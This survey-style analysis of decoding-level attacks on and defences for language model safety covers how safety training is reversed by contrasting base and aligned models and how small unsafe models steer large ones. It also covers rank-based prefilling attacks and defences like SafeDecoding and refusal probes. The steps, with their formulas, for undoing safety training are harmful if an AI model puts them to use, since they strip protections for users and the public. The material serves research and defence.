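The many tries a provider faces may come from many different people. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model can behave safely in a small test and still reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. They found that the highest probability of bad behaviour for any single request in a set grows predictably with the size of the set, which let them forecast the risk for up to a thousand times more requests than they had tested.

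### Searching within a probability bound

Random sampling mostly returns the same likely answers, so it is a slow way to find out whether a harmful one exists. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, ask the question directly. Their "jailbreak oracle" is a procedure that takes a model, a request and a decoding rule and determines whether any sufficiently probable answer is harmful. An answer r of n tokens counts if a judge calls it harmful and

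p(r | x) ≥ ε × L(n)

where L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of an ordinary answer under the same decoding rule, and ε sets how much less likely than that the harmful answer may be. The bound has to depend on length because every extra token lowers a text's probability.

In the main test ε was one in 10,000. Lin and colleagues wrongly describe this as meaning that a harmful answer may appear once in 10,000 generations. If each token had a probability of 0.9, an ordinary 100-token answer would have a probability of 0.003%, and the bound on any single harmful answer would be about three in a billion. Many slightly different harmful answers could add up to much more. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how often a user would see harm.

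One study searched for harmful answers to 128 requests on eight models, with ten minutes per request. At each model's default settings, the search succeeded on 95.3% of requests for Vicuna, 34.4% for Gemma 3, 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.0% for Llama 2. On Llama-3.1-8B, random sampling that processed as many tokens as the search succeeded on 11.7% of requests, about half the search's rate.

The sampling rule made a much larger difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search succeeded on more than 90% of requests under top-k, at every value of k tested, and on far fewer under top-p. Lin and colleagues explain that a confident refusal fills the top-p quota alone, as in the toy table, while top-k still admits unlikely tokens. The bound may also add to the gap, because a looser sampling rule makes ordinary answers less probable too, which lowers L(n) and may let the search accept less likely text.

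*SafeChain* found that the values of k and p hardly mattered, which seems to conflict with this result. However, *SafeChain* tested different models and used ordinary sampling, where a token that remains after truncation with a probability of 0.1% comes up only about once in a thousand draws. A search can find that token and continue from it. The high success rate under top-k therefore applies to someone who searches for unlikely tokens, not to a user who merely selects top-k in an interface.

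When the search found nothing, it had usually run out of time. On Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 31 requests, timed out on 89, and covered every answer within the bound on only 8. Thirty requests looked safe at the default settings but gave harmful answers when the settings changed slightly. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training has adapted too closely to the defaults. But because so many searches timed out, some of those requests may not have been safe at the defaults either.

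False successes are also a concern, because the search tested nearly ten thousand texts per request on average and could stop at the first one the judge accepted. Lin and colleagues chose the small language model that scores the texts because it led to the most discoveries, which doesn't show that those discoveries were correct.

One result suggests that the judge doesn't count just any answer as harmful. The researchers ran the search on a model trained with latent adversarial training, in which the model learns to refuse while a disturbance pushes its internal activations towards compliance. The search found no harmful answers at the default settings and succeeded on 3 of the 128 requests under top-k. Training can evidently protect unlikely paths as well as likely ones, at least against ten minutes of searching.

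### Choosing by rank

In Qi and colleagues' tests, training on recovery examples also protected fairly well against varied sampling settings. But sampling still picks tokens according to the model's probabilities. A user who runs the decoding loop can ignore those probabilities and choose tokens by their rank alone.

Suppose the parents give the toy model this training. After a forced "Yes", the logits are 9 for "No", 3 for "but" and 2 for "go", as in "go ahead". The probability of "go" is 0.09%, so fifty tries have only about a 4% chance of producing it. A user who reads the list and takes the third candidate gets it on the first try. If further training raises the logit of "No" to 15, the probability of "go" drops to about two in a million, but it is still third on the list.

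Vega and Singh (2026), in *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, showed that real models have this weakness. In models fine-tuned on recovery examples, they found harmful continuations among the twenty most likely tokens at each step. Their rank-assisted prefilling attack extracted harmful content by selecting those tokens instead of the more likely ones that led to a refusal.

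Ordinary refusal training puts little pressure on the order of the candidates below the refusal. The downward push on a wrong token's logit equals that token's probability, so once "go" falls to 0.09%, the push on it is only 0.0009. Training can therefore nearly reach its goal while "go" still ranks above thousands of irrelevant words.

As a remedy, Vega and Singh propose matching ranks as well as probabilities. After a harmful opening, the model should rank candidate tokens in the same order as in the refusals it learns from, so that its second and third choices also tend to be ways of refusing. Their training method, PRESTO (short for "prefill attention stopping"), aims to do this by penalising the model's attention to the harmful opening. In Kwon's experiment, blocking attention to the forced words made a base model continue harmfully much less often, which suggests why PRESTO could work.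 If the opening has less influence on the next token, it should also do less to raise the rank of harmful words.

Under the rank-assisted attack, PRESTO lowered the average StrongREJECT score by a factor of up to 4.7 across three open-weight models. The score measures how much an answer helps with a harmful request. This best-case ratio doesn't show how much harmful content remained. For example, a fall from 0.47 to 0.10 and one from 0.047 to 0.010 would both be 4.7-fold reductions, but only the second would leave an attacker with almost nothing.

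### Improbable and unreachable

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call safety training *support-preserving* if every answer that was possible before it remains possible afterwards:

if p_base(y | x) > 0, then p_trained(y | x) > 0

Softmax almost guarantees this condition, even when training works extremely well, because it never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. If the gap between "No" and "Yes" in the toy model were 50 instead of 5, a child who asked a billion times a second for a hundred thousand years would still have about an even chance of never seeing a "Yes". Another child who takes the second candidate on the list would get it on the first try. So whether an answer is reachable in practice depends on who chooses the tokens as well as on the model.

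Prompts can also make an improbable answer likely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part with weight α and a well-behaved part with weight 1 − α. A prompt shifts weight towards the part more likely to have produced it. If α is 0.1% and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad part, the two parts have about equal weight after three sentences, and the bad part has 99% after five. If safety training cuts α by another factor of ten, the attacker needs one more sentence. Wolf and colleagues prove that as long as α is above zero, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour. The proof assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets, and real models may not divide cleanly into two such parts.

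Someone who can choose any token can produce any text, just as they could by typing it, so no training can make a text unreachable in that sense. But training can limit how much of a harmful answer the model contributes. A user who picks each token from twenty candidates supplies at most 4.3 bits of information per token (the base-2 logarithm of 20), compared with up to 16.6 bits when picking freely from a vocabulary of 100,000. The user only has to recognise a good next token if the shortlist is useful, but has to supply the knowledge if it holds only different ways to refuse.

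Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but a decoding loop can, as the top-p cut did to "Yes" in the toy model. A user who cannot change the loop will then never get that token, however many times they try. Running the model in a loop without the cut restores the 0.7% probability of "Yes".

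## Running steering arithmetic in reverse

A user with suitable second and third models can measure which tokens safety training or steering has affected, then push their probabilities the other way. Users who raise the temperature or pick tokens by rank do so without this information.

Developers use the same measurement to steer. At each step, the decoding loop gets probabilities from a main model, a safer model and a less safe one, and combines them:

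log p′(v) = log p_main(v) + α × [log p_safer(v) − log p_less safe(v)] − log Z

Here α sets the strength, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes this family of methods as contrastive decoding. The safer and less safe models can be the same model given two different sets of instructions.

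The formula also allows a negative α, which still gives valid probabilities and has the same effect as swapping the safer and less safe models. Even defences use the contrast in both directions. *TERM* (2026) describes ROSE, which uses it to make answers safer, and Self-CD, which uses it to reduce needless refusals.

Suppose the main model in a toy example refuses 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the odds of refusal are five times as high in the safer model as in the less safe one, steering multiplies the main model's odds by 5^α.

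| Steering | α | Odds of refusal | Probability of refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As intended | 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Undone | 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Reversed | −1 | 4 to 5 | 44% |
| Reversed at double strength | −2 | 4 to 25 | 14% |

As in the birthday example, only reversal takes the model below its unsteered rate of refusal. Steering added 15 percentage points, while reversing it removes 36. The model already refused most of the time before steering, so its refusal rate had much more room to fall than to rise.

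### Reversing safety training

The same arithmetic works when the decoding loop contains no steering, because safety training also leaves a measurable difference between a base model and its safety-trained version. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these two models.

They start from a standard description of training, in which the developer looks for a model that scores well on a reward r while staying close to the base model in KL divergence. For a request x and a whole answer y, the solution is

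p_trained(y | x) = p_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where r also absorbs the strength of the pull towards the base model. Rearranging gives

r(x, y) = log p_trained(y | x) − log p_base(y | x) + log Z(x)

Anyone with both models can therefore work out how strongly training favoured one answer over another, without seeing the developer's reward. Zhou and colleagues checked this on a public set of preferred and rejected answers to harmful requests. In each of four model families, the reconstructed reward tended to be higher for the safe answers. Putting −αr in place of r then gives a model that aims for the opposite:

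p_reversed(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x)^(1+α) / p_trained(y | x)^α

If the child has the toy model from both before and after her parents retrained it, she can subtract the difference in weights from the original and get "Yes" 84.4% of the time, the same rate she would get by reversing the steering in her parents' decoding loop. Moving the safety measure into the weights doesn't stop her from reversing it, because she has the original model.

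The formula is exact for whole answers, but a decoding loop picks one token at a time. Zhou and colleagues apply it to each token separately, an approximation that ignores how each token affects the rest of the answer.

The researchers tested it on four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, using harmful and harmless requests from three datasets. The table shows the average share of answers that two automatic judges classified as harmful. The column "Base contrasted with itself" shows a control in which they contrasted the base model under hostile instructions with the same model under benign ones, so that safety training played no part.

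| Family | Safety-trained model, hostile instructions | Base model, hostile instructions | Base contrasted with itself | Base contrasted with safety-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

The base model shows what happens when safety training is undone, and the last column shows what happens when it is reversed. Reversal did best in 43 of 48 comparisons. All five exceptions involved harmful requests scored by the judge that is given only the answer.

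Only Alpaca's harmfulness rate doubled, although Zhou and colleagues say that the method doubles the harmfulness of base models. The rates of the other three models rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. Part of the increase is also unrelated to safety training. The self-contrast accounts for 20 of Alpaca's 30 points and fewer than 2 of Mistral's 12.

Half of the requests were harmless, and reversal made the answers to those more harmful too. On one set of harmless requests, the judge given both request and answer rated 23.5% of the reversed Llama 2 model's answers as harmful, against 5.3% for the base model. Harmful answers to harmless requests are of little use to an attacker. On harmful requests alone, the same judge's average for Llama 2 rose from 39% to 53%.

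### Too much of the shift

As Zhou and colleagues increased α, the harmful rate typically rose and then fell. One reason is that dividing one tiny probability by another can give a huge number. Suppose a base model gives "Yes" a probability of 60%, "No" 39.99% and the misspelling "Yse" 0.01%. Safety training cuts "Yes" to 20% and happens to cut "Yse" to 0.00001%. The ratio of base to trained probability is 3 for "Yes" but 1,000 for "Yse". The formula therefore amplifies the accidental drop more than the intended one, and the reversed model writes "Yse" 4.8% of the time at α = 1 and 95% of the time at α = 2.

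In a controlled experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a series of models with safety training of increasing strength, reversed each one, and compared them with models trained directly to be harmful. Over most of the range, the safer a model was, the more harmful it became when reversed, and the reversed models were more harmful than the directly trained ones. But with the strongest safety training, the reversed models tended to give answers too short to do much harm, and the directly trained models were far more harmful. The researchers suspect that the token-by-token approximation is too crude there.

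### Small models that shift a large one

Emulated disalignment needs the base version of the model under attack. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, get the difference from two small models instead, one safe and one unsafe, and apply it to a large safe one:

p′(v) ∝ p_large(v) × (p_small unsafe(v) / p_small safe(v))^α

If the large model refuses at odds of 4 to 1, the small safe model at 2 to 1 and the small unsafe model at 1 to 10, the unsafe model's odds are one twentieth of the safe model's. Multiplying the large model's odds by this ratio reduces them to 1 to 5, a 17% chance of refusal.

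The attack relies on shallow alignment. As the answer gets longer, the two small models' predictions become more alike, so the ratio moves towards 1 and the large model increasingly determines the answer by itself. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as an automated forced prefix, in which the small models adapt the opening to each request.

The small unsafe models were 7-billion-parameter models retrained on harmful examples, and they were used to attack five larger models. The table shows results on AdvBench, with GPT-4 scoring how harmful the answers were.

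| Large model | Success, no attack | Success, attacked | Harm score, no attack | Harm score, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.2% | 99.2% | 1.00 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.3% | 99.4% | 1.05 | 3.84 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 67.7% | 99.2% | 2.39 | 4.21 |
| Vicuna-13B | 85.0% | 100% | 3.12 | 4.23 |
| InternLM-20B | 92.1% | 100% | 3.37 | 4.54 |

The success rates are less impressive than they look. Three of the five models were counted as complying with most requests even without an attack, so either they were barely safe or the count was lenient. Some evidence suggests the count was lenient. Without an attack, Llama-2-13B was counted as complying with 38.0% of requests translated into French, yet a separate harm score for those answers was no higher than for its English refusals.

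The harm scores give a better comparison with other attacks. On Llama-2-70B, choosing the best temperature gave a success rate of 80.3% but an average GPT-4 harm score of only 1.75. An optimised suffix had a lower success rate, 56.2%, but a higher average harm score, 3.15.

The small unsafe Llama model succeeded on 96.5% of AdvBench requests by itself, which raises the question of whether the large model adds anything. The small model's harm score from GPT-4 was 3.47, compared with 4.07 for the attacked 70B model. The gap was wider on SALAD-Bench, which has more varied requests. There, a different harm score was 2.29 for the small model and 3.32 for the attacked 70B model. Zhao and colleagues also show that the two models' answers share few exact phrases, but different wording doesn't make an answer more useful.

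The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of small unsafe model. When Zhao and colleagues used an ordinary base model instead of one retrained on harmful examples, the success rate on Llama-2-70B fell from 99.2% to 35.7%, which they still call high. The drop makes sense because dividing a small base model's probabilities by those of its safe version reverses only the effect of safety training, so at best it undoes that training in the large model. A small model retrained to comply pushes the large model further toward compliance.

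The steering model's size mattered less, since one pruned to 1.3 billion parameters still got Llama-2-70B to comply with 74.0% of requests. Running two 7-billion-parameter models alongside a 70-billion-parameter one adds about 20% to the computation, while two 1.3-billion-parameter models add less than 4%.

As a defence, the researchers trained Llama-2-13B to make 200 harmful answers less likely. This lowered the attack's success by only 5 to 10 percentage points, compared with 20 to 40 for attacks that vary the sampling settings.

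### Newer models

In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) repeated weak-to-strong jailbreaking on two newer models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-120B. The attack still worked on the Llama model. On GPT-OSS-120B it succeeded less than 30% of the time, as did the plain multiplication and a version that adds differences between probabilities instead of multiplying by ratios.

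A hybrid of the two did much better. It multiplies when that would make a token less likely and adds when the token should become more likely, so the ratio between two tiny probabilities can't make an unlikely token such as "Yse" a thousand times more likely. With this rule, the attack's success rate on GPT-OSS-120B rose to that of the small unsafe model alone. The earlier failure therefore seems to come partly from numerical noise, and the model's resistance to the original attack is weak evidence that its safety training is robust. But matching the small model's success rate doesn't show that an attacker gains anything by using the large one.

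A test on mathematics gives clearer evidence of a gain. Lu and colleagues took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to refuse mathematics, and attacked it with a pair of 8-billion-parameter models. On the hardest level of a competition set, the small model that does not refuse solved 10% of problems alone, and the large model without refusal training solved 22%. Under attack, the refusing model solved 26% with plain multiplication, 19% with the hybrid and 11% to 15% with weak-to-strong jailbreaking, which in this test shifted only the start of each answer. With 300 problems the standard error is a little over 2 points, so the first two results are close to the large model's normal score and well above the small model's. Easier problems are less informative, because the small model already solved 85% of a set of school exercises.

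Lu and colleagues also offer an explanation of why simple multiplication works. They treat the three models as forecasters of what the large model would have written before its safety training. Suppose the small unsafe model's probabilities are right on average, and the small safe model predicts the large safe one without bias. Multiplying by the ratio then brings the large model's forecast closer to the truth. Its expected loss, measured as −log p for the right token, falls by at least

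KL = Σ p_small unsafe(v) × log(p_small unsafe(v) / p_small safe(v))

For the pair above, with odds of 1 to 10 and 2 to 1, that is about 0.73. No other rule can guarantee more from the same information. (The theorem as first stated has the two losses the wrong way round, but a more general version in the appendix has them right.)

The theorem measures how well the combined model recovers the model from before safety training. A helper retrained on harmful examples violates the theorem's first assumption. Lu and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the assumptions fail. This fits the results but does not predict how harmful the answers will be.

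### What the attacker needs

The formula subtracts one model's log-probability from another's for every token in the vocabulary, so it needs the full probabilities from every model involved. Open-weight models provide these. Hosted models usually return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, if any, and Zhou and colleagues left open whether that would be enough. By September 2026, full probabilities were no longer always necessary. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* reports successfully steering hosted models that return only text, provided the user can write the start of the answer.

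The models must also split text into the same tokens. If one has a single token for "birthday" and another has "birth" and "day", their lists of probabilities don't line up. The Llama 1, Llama 2 and Alpaca models in Zhou and colleagues' tests share a vocabulary, so the researchers could mix them. Contrasting the Llama 1 base model with the safety-trained Llama 2 gave a harmful rate of 33.5%, slightly above the 32.0% from contrasting it with its own safety-trained version. *ALIGNBEAM*, a defence that blends in probabilities from a small safe model, avoids this mismatch by converting that model's tokens to text and splitting the text again, so an attacker could presumably do the same.

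Finding a suitable second model can be harder. Emulated disalignment contrasts a model with its base version, so it can't be used if the developer never releases that version. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking needs a small model related to the target, and works well only after someone has removed the small model's safety training. The decoding attack therefore depends on an earlier attack on the small model's weights, though retraining a small model takes little compute.

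The attacks by Zhou and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues reversed or cancelled safety training, not a safety measure that a provider was running in its decoding loop. The algebra is the same in both cases, and if a provider published its steering models along with an open-weight model, an attacker would not have to search for a pair of models.

### The same mathematics with only a prompt

Many users can neither see probabilities nor change the decoding loop. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, describe their attacks with the mathematics that Zhou and colleagues use for training. They consider an attacker's own model that writes additions to a request. If ρ₀(q | x) is the probability that it adds the text q to the request x, and R(x, q) is the log-probability that the target then gives a chosen harmful answer, the best writer that stays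 close to the original is

ρ*(q | x) = ρ₀(q | x) × exp(R(x, q) / β) / Z(x)

where β sets how close it must stay. This has the same form as the formula for a safety-trained model, with a harmful goal in place of a safe one. But it changes the attacker's model and leaves the target's weights and decoding alone, so the attack is a bypass.

Sampling directly from ρ* is impractical, so the attacker draws N additions from ρ₀ and keeps the one with the highest R. Beetham and colleagues prove that the average reward then falls short of ρ*'s by at most KL(ρ*, ρ₀) / (N − 1). If the divergence is 10, the gap is at most 1 with 11 draws and at most 0.1 with 101.

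The bound is on average reward relative to the best writer of this kind, which may itself fail. *LIAR* (2024), an earlier version of the work, used GPT-2, a very small and old model, to write the additions. After a hundred tries per request, the attack succeeded on 97.1% of requests with Vicuna-7B but only 3.85% (4 of 104) with Llama-2-7B. Those rates come from matching phrases in the first 30 or so tokens, so even the 97.1% may include many useless answers.

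A second theorem concerns what Beetham and colleagues call the Safety-Net. Imagine training one model for harm without restriction and another for harm while keeping it close to the safe model. The Safety-Net is the difference in unsafe reward between them, so a large value means that the safe starting point holds the second model back. The theorem says that it is at most

max(R_unsafe − R_safe) − min(R_unsafe − R_safe), taken over all possible answers

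This is an upper bound, so it can be high even when the Safety-Net is zero. Estimates of the bound correlate only loosely with attack success. Llama-2-7B had the highest estimate of the six models, at 253, and Falcon-7B the lowest, at 211. But the attack succeeded on every request for a Pythia model with an estimate of 248, and on four fifths of them for Vicuna-13B, with an estimate of 250.

Beetham and colleagues treat a wide separation between safe and unsafe goals as protection, while Zhou and colleagues found that stronger safety training gives an attacker more to reverse. Both can be right because they consider attackers with different access. Suppose the steering in the example at the start of this section multiplied the odds of refusal by 20 instead of 5. For an attacker who can only submit requests, the odds of refusal would be 80 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. But if the attacker could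 flip the sign of the steering, the odds would be 4 to 20, and the model would refuse 17% of the time instead of 44%.

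## Safety methods built into the decoding loop

Defenders can use the same decoding techniques as attackers. Whoever runs the loop can force the response to open with a refusal instead of an agreement, or shift the probabilities towards a safer model instead of away from it. Researchers usually test these defences with the developer running the loop and the attacker only supplying text. They also test the same models without the defence, which shows how much safety remains if someone else runs the loop and leaves the defence out.

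### Boosting refusals in the first two tokens

SafeDecoding (Xu et al., 2024) uses a more cautious copy of the model, called the expert. To make the expert, Xu and colleagues had the original model write two refusals to each of 36 harmful requests, used GPT-4 to discard any that did not refuse, and trained a copy on the rest. The training takes less than a minute.

For each of the first two tokens of an answer, the loop runs both models and lists each one's most likely tokens. It makes the lists just long enough to have five tokens in common and keeps only those. Each remaining token v gets the score

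P(v) = p(v) + α × [p_expert(v) − p(v)], with α = 3

and the loop rescales the scores so that they sum to 1. On a harmless request the two models mostly agree, so the bracket is close to zero and little changes. Suppose instead that the child words her birthday request so cleverly that the toy model gives "Yes" 80%, "No" 15% and "Maybe" 5%, while the expert gives them 5%, 90% and 5%. The score of "No" becomes 0.15 + 3 × 0.75 = 2.40. The score of "Yes" becomes −1.45, which rules it out. "Maybe" stays at 0.05, so "No" ends up with a probability of 98%. From the third token on, the original model continues alone.

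Xu and colleagues assume that the developer runs this loop and that the attacker controls only the text that comes before the answer. They tried six prompt attacks on five models with about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the success rates of four of the attacks on Vicuna-7B, measured by matching refusal phrases. The last column shows the rates when the expert answers by itself.

| Vicuna-7B | No defence | SafeDecoding | Expert alone |
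| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised suffix | 100% | 4% | 8% |
| Prompt evolved by a search program | 88% | 0% | 8% |
| Request rewritten by another model | 88% | 4% | 18% |
| Request hidden in nested stories | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Usefulness score, out of 10 | 6.70 | 6.63 | 3.46 |

Phrase matching is an unreliable way to judge responses, but GPT-4's harm scores show the same pattern here. For the optimised suffix, the average score fell from 4.7 to 1.12 on a scale from 1 to 5. The method added 7% to the time per token on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2.

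SafeDecoding works less well on a model with little tendency to refuse. On Dolphin, an "uncensored" version of Llama 2, the nested-story attack succeeded every time with or without the defence. The model may also refuse in its first few words and then comply, which happened in 31 of 250 answers. A phrase matcher counts such answers as safe.

### Forcing the first token of a refusal

D-STT (short for "decoding safety trigger tokens") needs no expert and intervenes only once. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *One Trigger Token Is Enough*, collected 72 refusals from each model they wanted to protect and counted the first tokens. At the start of every answer, the loop draws the first token from those frequencies:

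P(v) = (number of refusals that start with v) / 72

The model then writes the rest as usual. When Gu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests, all of its refusals started with "I". D-STT therefore amounts to a forced one-token prefix chosen by the developer.

The loop inserts this token before harmless answers too, so the token must not commit the model to refusing. When someone asked Llama 2 how to wrap a present neatly, it extended the inserted "I" to "I'm glad you asked!" and gave ordinary instructions. Forcing one token reduced the model's usefulness score by about 1.5%, while forcing four reduced it by 23.5%.

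The forced token still has to be one that starts refusals. In a control experiment on Vicuna, Gu and colleagues forced the neutral opening "Hi" instead. An attack in which another model rewrites the request then succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 6% under D-STT and 88% with no defence. Interrupting the opening the attacker wants therefore provides about half of the protection, and the refusal token provides the rest.

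Gu and colleagues tested eight attacks on five models, again with an attacker who only writes prompts. On Vicuna, seven of the attacks each succeeded at most 6% of the time. The eighth, which disguises the request as a task such as completing a story, still succeeded 46% of the time. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, D-STT lowered the success rate of that attack only from 74% to 44%, and of a set of ready-made attack templates from 58% to 42%. SafeDecoding did worse on this model and on Gemma-2-9B, where it often produced empty answers.

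Gu and colleagues also designed an attack against D-STT, a prompt instructing the model to avoid the words that usually come second in a refusal. It succeeded 32% of the time on undefended Vicuna and never with D-STT running. A forced prefix would have been a harder test, because the user's words would take the position at the start of the answer that D-STT needs. They acknowledge that their method relies on shallow alignment, but argue that most attacks cannot yet reliably produce harmful text in the middle of an answer. That may be true of attacks made through prompts, but a user who can write the start of the answer can do this reliably.

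### Mixing in a safer model

*ALIGNBEAM* is meant for organisations that adapt a model to a field such as medicine or finance and find that it has stopped refusing. The organisation runs the loop and adds a small safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in the main tests. For each early token, the loop takes the small model's 50 most likely tokens, converts them to the main model's vocabulary, drops those that don't correspond to a single token there, and averages the two sets of probabilities:

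P(v) = α × p_safe(v) + (1 − α) × p_main(v), with α = 0.5

With the probabilities from the SafeDecoding example, "No" gets 52.5% and "Yes" 42.5%. This method changes the main model's probabilities less than SafeDecoding does, because it moves them halfway to the cautious model's, while SafeDecoding moves them past that model's. The loop then starts three versions of the answer from the three most likely tokens and uses the mixture up to the sixth token (the twentieth for one model). The main model finishes each version alone, and a small judging model picks the safest.

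Averaged over five models, this raised the share of AdvBench requests refused from 38.1% to 91.5%, measured by phrase matching. A harm judge showed a smaller improvement, from 66.5% safe answers to 97.2%, because it had already counted many garbled answers as safe. On WildJailbreak, which spreads the harmful request over several sentences, refusals rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. The tests did not cover forced prefixes, multi-turn conversations, or attackers who adapt to the defence.

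A much simpler method did about as well as ALIGNBEAM on one model, the Llama-3.1-8B base model. When the researchers started every answer with a fixed refusal phrase, the harm judge rated 99.0% of the model's AdvBench answers safe, compared with 98.3% for ALIGNBEAM. The model refused 23.7% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests with the fixed phrase, 22.3% with ALIGNBEAM and 11.0% with no defence. ALIGNBEAM took about five times as long as ordinary decoding. On this model at least, nearly all of the benefit comes from starting a refusal, as one would expect from Qi and colleagues' forced-opening experiments.

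### Checking partway through the answer

SafeDecoding, D-STT and ALIGNBEAM all act at the start of an answer, so a user who forces a long enough opening can get past them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (ByteDance and university researchers, ICLR 2026) acts throughout the answer. In a chat, each of the model's turns opens with a marker, and the refusals in its safety training come directly after that marker. The decoding loop pauses at intervals, copies the text so far, and adds the marker to the end of the copy.

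In the rethinking version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens. If they contain a refusal, the loop stops the answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the answer. In the toy model, the copy might read "Yes, go ahead and open the", followed by the marker, and the model might then write "No, please wait until Saturday."

The other version is a probe, which doesn't generate any text. It reads the activations h at the inserted marker and stops the answer if

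w · h + b > 0

where the researchers fitted the weights w and the offset b to 30,000 conversations labelled harmful or harmless. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is.

To test both versions, *Any-Depth Alignment* fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and used the openings of its long answers as forced prefixes. The table shows how often either Gemma-2-9B or the loop around it refused to continue after 500 forced tokens.

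| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Training on recovery examples | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Rethinking | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Probe | 100% | 99.7% |

The probe stopped only 0.4% of harmless answers to questions written to sound alarming. It also reduced the average success rate of four prompt attacks on the same model from over 50% to 2%. Rethinking doesn't need access to activations, so the researchers could try it on a hosted model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 forced tokens, but with rethinking it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500.

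Harmful text is fairly easy to recognise once it runs to 500 tokens, though. A separate filter from IBM, reading the same requests and forced prefixes, caught 99.6% on AdvBench. The probe's main advantage over a filter is therefore that it takes little compute, so the loop can check often enough to stop an answer early. The model may still output a few harmful tokens between checks.

A newer method restores the refusal signal instead of stopping the answer. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked two signals inside the network, one associated with harmful requests and one with refusing, as it read a forced prefix. Both weakened as the prefix went on. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level of a harmless request, but the harmfulness signal had not. This fits Kwon's finding that a forced prefix doesn't prevent a model from detecting harm.

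J-Anchor measures both signals just before the forced words, where the user has not yet affected the answer, and sets a target for refusal:

target = ρ × max(refusal score, harmfulness score)

A score of 0 is the average for harmless requests, and ρ sets the strength. If the two initial scores are 3 and 2 and ρ is 1, the target is 3. At each later position, forced or not, the loop can add enough of the refusal direction to raise the refusal score to the target. If the forced words have pulled that score down to 0.5, the loop adds 2.5. If both initial scores are low, it adds nothing. Yang and colleagues report that this method substantially reduced attack success with short and long forced prefixes on several families of open-weight models.

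### Resisting a forced prefix and surviving removal

Any-Depth Alignment and J-Anchor resist a forced prefix while they are running, but this doesn't show that they protect against an adversary who can turn them off.

*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a defence in which special tokens trigger the replacement of an unsafe passage. It assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights and how the defence works, and can write the start of the answer, but cannot use the special tokens in a prompt or change their logits. The researchers call this "realistic provider control over safety tokens", which is true for a hosted model. On a downloaded copy, however, the user could subtract a large number from those tokens' logits, and the model would never replace an unsafe passage.

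The baselines in each study show what removal would leave.

| Method and test | Measure | Method running | Ordinary loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDecoding, optimised suffix on Vicuna-7B | Attack success | 4% | 100% |
| D-STT, optimised suffix on Vicuna-7B | Attack success | 0% | 98% |
| ALIGNBEAM, AdvBench, average of five models | Refusals | 91.5% | 38.1% |
| Any-Depth Alignment (probe), 500 forced tokens on Gemma-2-9B | Refusals | 100% | 0.4% |

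The probe stopped every forced-prefix attack in its table row, but using an ordinary decoding loop returns the refusal rate to almost zero. Training on recovery examples stopped only 58.1% of the same attacks, though a user can't remove that protection just by switching loops.

The probe holds up better than training on recovery examples when a user can change the weights but not the decoding loop. Any-Depth Alignment fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on harmful answers, and the probe still caught about 90% of forced-prefix attacks. For the model trained on recovery examples, just 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut the refusal rate from 90% to 10% with 100 forced tokens. A probe suits a company that both fine-tunes models for its customers and runs them.

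### The removal argument

The case against relying on decoding-level safety for open-weight models is short:

1. The protection acts only when the decoding loop runs it.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can run them in a different loop.
3. In a loop without the protection, the model behaves as its weights dictate.
4. The protection therefore adds nothing against a person who holds the weights.

*Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges that a user could disable its checks, and says the method is "most realistic where the inference stack is under operator control".

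*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) proposes a decoding loop that samples only tokens whose safety value is above a threshold. Like a top-p cut, the filter excludes tokens only while that loop is running.

People can almost certainly run the weights without the protection, a step Casper and colleagues call trivial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists removing safety code as something malicious actors can do. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), control mechanisms cannot constrain the inputs or outputs of an open-weight model, because users have direct access to it. Often there is nothing to remove, since someone who runs downloaded weights in an ordinary decoding program doesn't have SafeDecoding unless they install it.

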